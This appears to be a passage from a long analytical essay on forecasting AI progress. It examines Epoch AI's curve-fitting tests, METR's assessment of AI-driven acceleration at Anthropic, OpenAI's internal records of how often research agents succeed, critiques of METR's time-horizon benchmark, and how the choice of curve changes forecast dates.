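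However, mathematicians and AI researchers are unusual in that they can often check an AI's work with little effort and need no regulator's approval to use it. Their adoption of AI does not show that hospitals or courts will move as quickly. Average adoption across the economy is the better guide to productivity and wages, while the fastest adopters matter more for AI research and misuse.

Neither Jones nor Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change to be harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor think the downsides of AI will probably resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. They also point to AI companions and to "AI psychosis", which surprised most observers, and they think no one can predict the social effects of even current AI three to five years ahead. They disagree with the AI Futures Project about how soon AI's effects will arrive, and therefore how long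 institutions will have to adapt, and about how dangerous AI could become. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, and they think people can control advanced AI without ensuring that it shares human goals. The AI Futures Project rejects both claims. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

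Jones thinks the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion on AI safety, about a third of 1% of its GDP. He also warns that weak links may speed up the risks while delaying the benefits. Large economic gains require automating nearly all the weak links, but an attacker who uses AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one.

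## Whether progress has sped up

The three models predict different rates of progress, which recent measurements can begin to test. Under exponential growth, the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon each rise by a constant amount every year. Under an S-curve, the yearly gains shrink as progress nears its ceiling, and a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate progress makes them grow.

The measurements point to two speed-ups. One came in 2024, along with the first reasoning models, and the other began at Anthropic around October 2025. The second is more likely to reflect a feedback loop, but much of the evidence for it is secret.

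### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures of capability. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks and the fourth from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data.

| Curve | What happens to the yearly gain |
|---|---|
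| One straight line | Stays constant |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning models and for all others | Changes once |
| A line with at most one bend | Changes once or not at all |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

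Because flexible curves fit past data easily, Epoch AI tested each curve on data it had not been fitted to. It fitted the curves to the first few models, measured their prediction errors for models from the following months, then added one more model and repeated the process. It chose predictions up to six months ahead as its main test before seeing the results.

A single straight line fits the data since 2023 on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index less well than curves that allow for a speed-up. The pair of lines fits best across the three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the others and improved two to three times as fast. The conclusion held when Epoch AI counted only the main numbered releases of three large developers, and when it corrected for more frequent releases, which can make progress look faster.

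WeirdML was the exception, where a single straight line fit best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real change in slope would be hard to detect.

None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the test is a poor guide to whether progress will later level off in an S-curve. It is evidence against a slowdown already under way in April, because the second of the two lines could have been flatter than the first but was steeper on three measures.

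### One jump or a continuing climb

Two straight lines describe a single change of pace, with progress moving at a faster but constant rate after reasoning models arrived. A feedback loop should instead make the line keep bending upwards. Epoch AI could not rule out such continuing acceleration, since several of the continuously accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures.

An example shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose the best ECI score rose by 7 points a year until September 2024, then by 14 points a year. By April 2026, 19 months later, it would have gained 22 points. If the rate had instead climbed steadily from 7 points a year, starting in September 2024, the score could have gained the same 22 points, and the two curves would never have been more than 3 points apart during those months. But by April 2026 the second curve would be rising at 21 points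 a year, and over the next twelve months it would gain 25 points while the first gained 14.

Later scores fit the single jump better than the accelerating curve. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher on the ECI than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier. The constant rate in the example implies a gain of 15 points over those months, and the accelerating curve implies about 21. This is weak evidence because it compares only two models, both public.

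The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the 2024 speed-up. Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, says the speed-up came at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough, in his judgement, to make researchers at AI companies faster. He suspects that developers were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, which can only produce a temporary burst. *METR Time Horizons* gives the same explanation for the faster growth in time horizons, with reinforcement learning as the method. Epoch AI adds that several changes, for which "reasoning models" is shorthand, came within a few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, and their models used more computing power to answer each question and began writing out their reasoning.

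The two-line description is also of limited use for forecasting. Nobody could have drawn the second line in early 2024, because there were no reasoning models yet, and forecasters may be equally unable to foresee the next change of method.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Its staff had worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. They found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

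METR's overall judgement allows a wider range than the interval. In the passages that thezvi quotes, METR puts Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but says that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The journalist Eric Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, notes that the estimate of 1.9 also varies beyond its interval when METR chooses different methods.

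One such choice is the date at which the faster trend begins. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, it calculated the change of slope for three starting points, which hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists:

| Model at which the trend changes | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
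| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The last ratio is weak evidence because the trend after Opus 4.6 covered only two months. The first is more informative because Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, almost exactly when METR places the change, and METR found nearly the same ratio with half a year of additional models. In April the speed-up could still have been a fluke caused by one unusually good model, but that is much less likely now.

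Part of METR's result depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. thezvi concedes that a reader looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

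If five points on Anthropic's index also correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon would double about every four months at the old rate of 14.8 points a year and about every nine weeks at 1.9 times that rate.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

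METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk, but it warns that the redactions leave the public relying on its judgement far more than is ideal. The warning appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report's opening. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. AP reports that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

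The same caution applies to METR's finding of no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would seriously hold back progress in the next twelve months. METR's understanding of those limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view. Outsiders have more reason to trust the 1.9 figure, which at least has a published interval, than this forecast.

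### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, again with wide uncertainty. Progress at 1.9 times the normal pace is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so on this estimate AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff told METR that AI helps mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

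Anthropic's employees think they have gained far more than that. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February the median researcher felt twice as productive with Opus 4.6, and that the average estimate for Mythos Preview was a factor of 4. By October, according to The Indian Express, employees using the strongest internal model estimated a factor of about 12. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

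Todd's figures allow a rough conversion from one to the other. He reckons that a 1.6-fold increase in researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.2, because research also needs computing power. If progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, that power is

ln 1.2 / ln 1.6 ≈ 0.39

Researchers would then have to be about four times as productive for AI to speed up progress 1.7 times. If they were twelve times as productive, progress would be 2.6 times as fast, which is near the top of METR's range.

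Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that for a true factor of four, AI would have to be as useful as letting every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt considered this very unlikely for Mythos Preview and estimated a factor of about 1.6. Self-reported gains have since tripled. If the real gains tripled too, the factor is now about 4.8, which is enough to produce METR's result. The numbers are therefore compatible, though all of them are uncertain.

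Evidence from code is no firmer. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this increase that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR reviewed the risk report containing that assessment and concluded that it understated the acceleration.

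The feedback argument also requires the pace to keep rising. METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. This could mean that the loop is strengthening, or that AI took over just as a temporary boost from elsewhere ran out, leaving the pace unchanged. A single slope for the whole year cannot distinguish the two, although METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again.

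### Catching up, spending and benchmark tuning

Todd suggested in the spring that Anthropic, which had lagged behind on the ECI, might be catching up. A company that is behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while by adopting what they have already worked out. The ECI data fit this idea, since the best public score has kept rising by about 15 points a year while Anthropic's own index has risen by about 28.

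Anthropic catching up with the leaders cannot explain the whole difference. For that, it would have had to start about 13 points behind, or nearly eleven months at the leaders' pace. Yet Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a longer time horizon than any model METR had measured before. The two indexes also use different benchmarks. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long-running tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch AI's. Anthropic may therefore have been behind in mathematics but not in coding, in which case catching up explains part of the speed-up.

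Combined revenue can grow at an increasing rate just because a faster-growing company is catching up with a larger one. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, and the slower one starts nine times as large, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

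Higher spending might also explain the speed-up. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested a much larger model and a training run that Anthropic could not keep scaling up at that rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This considerably weakens Todd's explanation, but a fast-growing company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR accepts that it might be overestimating the acceleration if it has given too little weight to factors other than AI in Anthropic's research.

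The gains may also be narrower than the word "capabilities" suggests. All three of Epoch AI's accelerating measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. The choice of tests also affects Anthropic's index. abstatisticalconsulting notes in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* that Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25, and that all the values on the new chart moved slightly.

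Todd proposed a test before METR measured Mythos. Based on Anthropic's index, he expected the model to have an 80% time horizon of about six hours, which would have meant six months of progress in two months. METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version. The time horizon therefore showed a smaller jump than Anthropic's index, which is what we would expect if part of the index's jump was specific to the benchmarks it uses.

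### How forecasters responded

Some forecasters had shortened their timelines before METR's report. Redwood Research raised its probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, and the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in the spring.

The report caused a larger shift because it contradicted specific expectations. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, a range entirely below METR's confidence interval. In response, Lifland moved his median for full automation to 2027. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already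 crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

These revisions show that the result surprised well-informed people, which is a good reason for others to take it seriously. But nearly all the revisions were made in response to the same company's data, so they are not additional evidence of acceleration.

### Predictions for 2027

The views' predictions now differ noticeably. The next table starts from 28 points a year on Anthropic's index, 1.9 times the earlier 14.8, and applies the five-point rule. The 10% in the feedback row and the halving in the S-curve row are illustrative.

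| View | Gain from October 2026 to October 2027 | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The speed-up was temporary, and the old rate returns | 15 points | 8 times |
| S-curve, with the rate halving during the year | 21 points | 19 times |
| Steady exponential at the new rate | 28 points | 49 times |
| Feedback, with each doubling taking 10% less time | 39 points | 230 times |

The third row also covers linear progress on the index, and forecasters who expect slow diffusion could accept any row.

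One more year of data may not be enough to choose among all four. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate equals 22 to 41 points a year. An equally precise measurement centred on 28 points would rule out a return to the old rate but could not distinguish a constant pace from the accelerating one.

The companies could also change the result on purpose. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to improve their models more slowly. If they do, a smaller gain in 2027 will be weak evidence that AI was approaching a ceiling.

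## Whether benchmark curves describe real work

Nearly all the growth rates in this debate come from benchmarks, whose tasks are self-contained and usually have an answer that a program can check. Ordinary work is rarely like that. Using these growth rates to forecast effects on jobs, research or social damage therefore requires assuming that AI improves at real work at the same rate as it does on benchmarks.

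That assumption can fail in two ways. Benchmarks may overstate the level of AI's ability at real work, or they may overstate how fast that ability grows. Write *h* for the time horizon on a benchmark and *w* for the horizon on real work, and suppose that

*w* = *c*·*h*^*s*

If *s* is 1, the real-work horizon stays a constant fraction of the benchmark horizon. Both double at the same rate, and the real-work horizon lags by a fixed time. A 32-fold gap, for instance, is a delay of five doublings. If *s* is less than 1, the real-work horizon still grows exponentially, but more slowly, and the gap keeps widening. If *s* is 0.5 and the benchmark horizon doubles every four months, the real-work horizon doubles every eight.

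### Records from inside the companies

The most direct evidence comes from AI companies' records of their own research. For *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably take and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people often had to step in, including in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

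In November, OpenAI published an update with success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

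In September, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition specifies that the system works under human direction. Agents working without human direction still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours in October.

Ramez Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, or 41 times as long. He concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about current ability and future growth.

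Naam's OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. A rough check is to draw a success curve of METR's type through OpenAI's two headline rates, assuming each rate applies at the geometric middle of its range, 2.8 or 5.7 hours. Without any adjustment, the October curve reaches 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at 16 minutes. The 80% horizon rises to 26 minutes if one task in ten was impossible, and to 44 minutes if one in five was.

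The exact match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since this curve extends far below the two-hour tasks at its lower end. But no plausible allowance for impossible tasks brings the figure near nine hours. Naam is right that the level is low on OpenAI's measure of task length.

The gap is also large at 50% success. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's November finding that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. If METR used its usual 50% threshold, that is about 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's data.

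### Two measures of task length

Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times skilled people who are new to the project. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take. Someone who already knows the code may be much faster, and Naam mentions estimates of up to a tenfold difference.

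If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an experienced insider would take, a tenfold difference in units would reduce Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4, which is only about two doublings. But OpenAI described the length in September only as the estimated time a human would take, so it's unclear how much of this correction applies.

Failure also means something different in the two sets of data. METR writes its tasks to be well specified, with clear criteria for success. A researcher at OpenAI may ask for something vague, and a colleague given the same request might fail too. An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard for people, who often fail even METR's well-specified tasks.

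Benchmarks probably overstate how much work an agent can do unaided inside an AI company, but likely by less than a factor of 33.

### Whether the gap is widening

Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If so, benchmarks overstate the growth rate as well, which matters more for a long-range forecast.

OpenAI's headline rates don't settle this. The next table extends the rough check to both months, first with a different slope for the success curve in each month and then with the average slope for both.

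| Slope of the success curve | Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different each month | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Different each month | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Same in both months | 50% | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| Same in both months | 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

Faisal reports that METR's benchmark horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, that is a doubling every 3.7 months. Depending on the slope, real work is either keeping pace with the benchmarks or falling far behind at 80% success.

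The two readings differ because success rose proportionally more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which makes October's curve flatter. If the flattening is real, agents became much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. If it is noise, real-work horizons grew about as fast as benchmark horizons. On METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope shared by all models generally predicts left-out results better than separate slopes, though OpenAI's messier tasks may not behave the same way. Naam works from OpenAI's monthly charts, which cover several ranges of task length. His reading deserves more weight at the 80% threshold than an extrapolation from two points, but it covers only four months.

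Changes in the tasks researchers give agents could also distort the trend. The same Russian article relays OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. OpenAI reported in September that agents were doing notably more monitoring of training runs, which had the 79% success rate. If all other work had a success rate of 25% and monitoring grew from 10% to 30% of tasks, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 41% without any improvement in the models. But researchers also delegated more high-level and long tasks over the year, which may have lowered success rates.

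The evidence that benchmarks overstate the level is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they overstate the growth rate. The difference matters in practice because going from 16 minutes to nine hours takes about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's recent pace but eight years at one doubling every 19 months.

### Objections to METR's tasks

Critics had questioned METR's tasks before the companies released any data. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin lists five ways the tasks differ from real work, all of which METR's original paper acknowledged. A program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the environment changes little unless the AI acts on it. METR also scored the longer tasks for messiness, and no model it tested succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.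 Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. In follow-up research, AI systems performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In defense of the trend, METR points to similar exponential growth it found in other fields, though at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A forecaster interested in accountancy, for example, would need to estimate the horizon there separately, even if the doubling time were the same.

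Witkin also criticises how METR timed people. For the main set of tasks, METR used about three successful attempts per task, mostly by engineers recruited through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which rewards working slowly, although they could also earn bonuses for success and speed. If everyone worked too slowly by the same proportion, the curve would be too high but its growth rate would be unaffected.

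Witkin found that about a third of the task groups he could identify had public solutions, which models could have memorised. But when METR left out all its public tasks in March, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by less than half.

An error that varies with task length would be more serious, because it would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler identifies a possible error of this kind that outsiders cannot yet test. METR may have had stronger engineers on the harder tasks, which would make its lengths for those tasks too short relative to the easy ones. Time horizons would then have grown faster than METR's chart indicates. By contrast, counting people's failed attempts mainly affects the level, raising horizons by 28–47%.

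The level is least certain at the top of the scale, where METR timed people on few of the tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change Opus 4.6's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Better measurements would be expensive, since timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of pay.

### Reliability and the 50% threshold

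In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard, and that unreliability has always been generative AI's main weakness. He adds that the chart covers only software, and that early doublings may not continue, just as a baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doubling it at that rate.

How much the threshold matters depends on how easily users can check the output. A programmer who can test an agent's code and discard the failures may gain a lot from a 50% success rate, but a business that sends the output straight to customers needs a higher rate.

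METR answers that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could badly distort the result. These are good reasons not to publish a 99% horizon, but METR's expectation remains untested. OpenAI's records give some reason to doubt it, since on one reading their 80% horizon grew far more slowly than their 50% horizon.

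A year earlier, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus had praised the care METR took over its tasks but objected to the chart's premise that the time people need for a task measures how hard it is. Statisticians can test that premise on METR's own data.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis replaced METR's straight-line relationship between task difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take with a flexible curve. Their second model also estimates a separate difficulty for each task and accounts for similarities between related tasks and between repeated attempts.

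In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than attempts at six different tasks.

Both statistical models in the reanalysis predicted held-out results better than the straight-line method on all 12 measures. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes mainly affects AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the methods give almost the same results, so the reanalysis is no reason to lower the latest horizon estimates.

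It doesn't undermine the long-run trend either. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly don't challenge the exponential growth. Their second model also produces a score for each AI's underlying ability, before any conversion into human time. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So the conversion into hours doesn't create the steady rise, even though the conversion is poor in the middle of the scale.

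For software, the results mostly support METR against Marcus, because the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well over the suite as a whole. His objection is stronger outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success in understanding videos. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a wide range of economically relevant tasks.

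The reanalysis cannot settle whether the curves describe real work, because Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks are representative. They also warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could change beyond 30 hours, the length of their longest tasks. If difficulty hardly rises between one-week and one-month tasks, a small gain in ability would greatly lengthen the time horizon. If it rises steeply, the horizon could stall while AI kept improving.

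### Tasks that require judgement

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes work that is hard to score automatically. In one test, which Newsroom America describes, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models had still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the models' weakness on them did not surprise him.

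The feedback argument relies heavily on AI developing this kind of judgement, but OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a very small share of its agents' output in August.

Nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for AI judgement. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is compatible with linear growth, exponential growth or an S-curve, because it gives only two grades on a coarse scale.

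## How forecasters choose a curve, and how much the conclusion depends on it

Two grades are too few to identify a curve. Even with METR's seven-year record of time horizons, a forecaster must decide what to measure, which AI models to include, where to start the trend, how to measure error and which curves to try before predicting a date. The forecaster must also decide whether to trust the curve that fits best, a model of what causes progress, or a default rule such as Lindy's law. Some of these decisions move the date by weeks and others by decades.

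### From a metric to a trend

The AI Futures Project has tried more metrics than most forecasters. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts with revenue. Leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year, close to the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admits that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but still gives it some weight.

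Other forecasters have estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain and when developers would have it. Ajeya Cotra used this approach in 2020 and got a median date of 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040, and the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms. Updating the data moved the date about as far as changing the model had.

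The AI Futures Project settled on time horizons, which measure ability more directly, but nobody knows how long a horizon is enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder, wondered whether an AI that replaces a company's programmers needs an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. Those are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three and a half years at METR's doubling time of 131 days. By August 2026 the group doubted that any finite horizon would be enough, which is one reason it now prefers coding uplift.

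Uplift has a clearer end point but is harder to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a randomised trial of AI's effect on developers' speed that had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. Others were running several agents at once, so the time they spent on one task was no longer a good measure of their speed.

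The choice of scale also affects forecasts of uplift. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Uplift grew 3.2-fold, while its excess over 1 grew twelvefold. The update extrapolates the excess because an uplift of 1 means no help. Exponential forecasts based on the same two survey results therefore differ. Uplift would go from 4 to 20 in about ten months if uplift itself kept growing at its own exponential rate, but in about five months if the excess did.

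Once a forecaster has chosen a metric, the estimated rate of progress depends on which data they include. METR's estimated doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that, with the new tasks, the points for the whole period fit a straight line slightly less well. Including unreleased models also raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up.

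The newest models dominate the fit when error is measured in minutes, whereas measuring it in logarithms weights old and new models equally. Kokotajlo points out that, because METR reads each horizon from a fitted success curve, an AI that gets strictly better at some group of tasks can end up with a *shorter* horizon. This can happen when the AI's horizon is longer than most of the tasks, because extra successes on the short ones make the curve steeper, which can move its 50% point to a shorter task length. He guesses that the effect is small in practice.

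### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

The list of candidate curves matters most when it includes an S-curve, because the ceiling is the number a long-range forecaster most wants and the one early data say least about. The approximation behind METR's refusal to fit a logistic curve has an exact version. Take the logistic formula with ceiling *K*, growth rate *r* and inflection date *t*₀, and turn it upside down:

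1/*y* = (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))) / *K* = 1/*K* + 1/*x*, where *x* = (*K*·e^(−*rt*₀))·e^(*rt*)

Here *x* is the plain exponential that early data can determine. Apart from its part in *x*, the ceiling *K* enters only through the term 1/*K*, which is tiny while *x* is far below *K*. A high ceiling with a late bend therefore fits the early data as well as a low ceiling with an early bend.

The table applies the formula to two ceilings. At a doubling time of 131 days, the curve with the higher ceiling reaches its inflection point 14 months after the other.

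| Plain exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 4 hours | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 16 hours | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 64 hours | 60 | 39 |
| 167 hours | 143 | 63 |
| 1,000 hours | 500 | 91 |

When the exponential reaches 16 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours is only 14% below it. METR's measurement of a single model is uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. Averaging over *n* models divides that error, measured in doublings, by √*n*, so a forecaster would need about 22 models at this level to detect the gap, or about 1,900 if the ceiling were 1,000 hours. The true numbers are higher, because the forecaster does not know the exponential exactly and the errors are not independent, since METR tests every model on much the same tasks.

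### One forecast through seven curves

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will reach a 50% horizon of a working month, or 167 hours. The forecaster could start from Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Starting from 16 hours, a working month is 3.4 doublings away.

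The next table starts every curve at exactly 16 hours and adds a nearer and a more distant target. The straight line adds 14 hours a year, the gain from o3 to Mythos Preview. Both S-curves have an early doubling time of 131 days.

| Curve | 32 hours | A working month (167 hours) | A working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 89 days | Jul 2026 | Feb 2027 | Dec 2027 |
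| Exponential, every 131 days | Aug 2026 | Jun 2027 | Oct 2028 |
| Exponential, every 196 days | Oct 2026 | Jan 2028 | Jan 2030 |
| First doubling 131 days, each later one 10% shorter | Aug 2026 | May 2027 | Feb 2028 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 hours | Aug 2026 | Jul 2027 | never |
| S-curve, ceiling of 100 hours | Sep 2026 | never | never |
| Straight line | May 2027 | 2037 | 2168 |

Over one doubling, all the models except the straight line give dates within about three months of each other. For the working month, the three exponentials give dates a year apart, but switching from a constant 131-day doubling time to a shrinking one brings the date forward by only seven weeks, and a ceiling of 1,000 hours delays it by a month. A forecaster looking one year ahead should therefore focus mainly on the growth rate, unless there is reason to think a ceiling is very close.

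The order of importance changes when the target is a working year. The shrinking doubling time now brings the forecast date forward by almost eight months, and the ceiling, which hardly mattered before, puts the target out of reach. Long forecasts depend on the shape of the curve, which the early data cannot determine.

The starting level also matters more than usual because the target is so close. At 131 days per doubling, a true horizon of 55 hours for Mythos Preview would bring the working month forward to November 2026, and one of 8.5 hours would delay it to October 2027. Changing the doubling time produces an equally wide range. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% has a similar effect. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, which is 5.8 doublings short of a working month, so the date would be April 2028.

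### Causal models

A forecaster can model what drives progress, such as computing power, research staff and AI's own help, instead of choosing a curve directly. One advantage is that a causal model can account for a slowdown in chip production before it appears in the benchmarks. But the shape of the curve then depends on the model's parameters, some of which are guesses.

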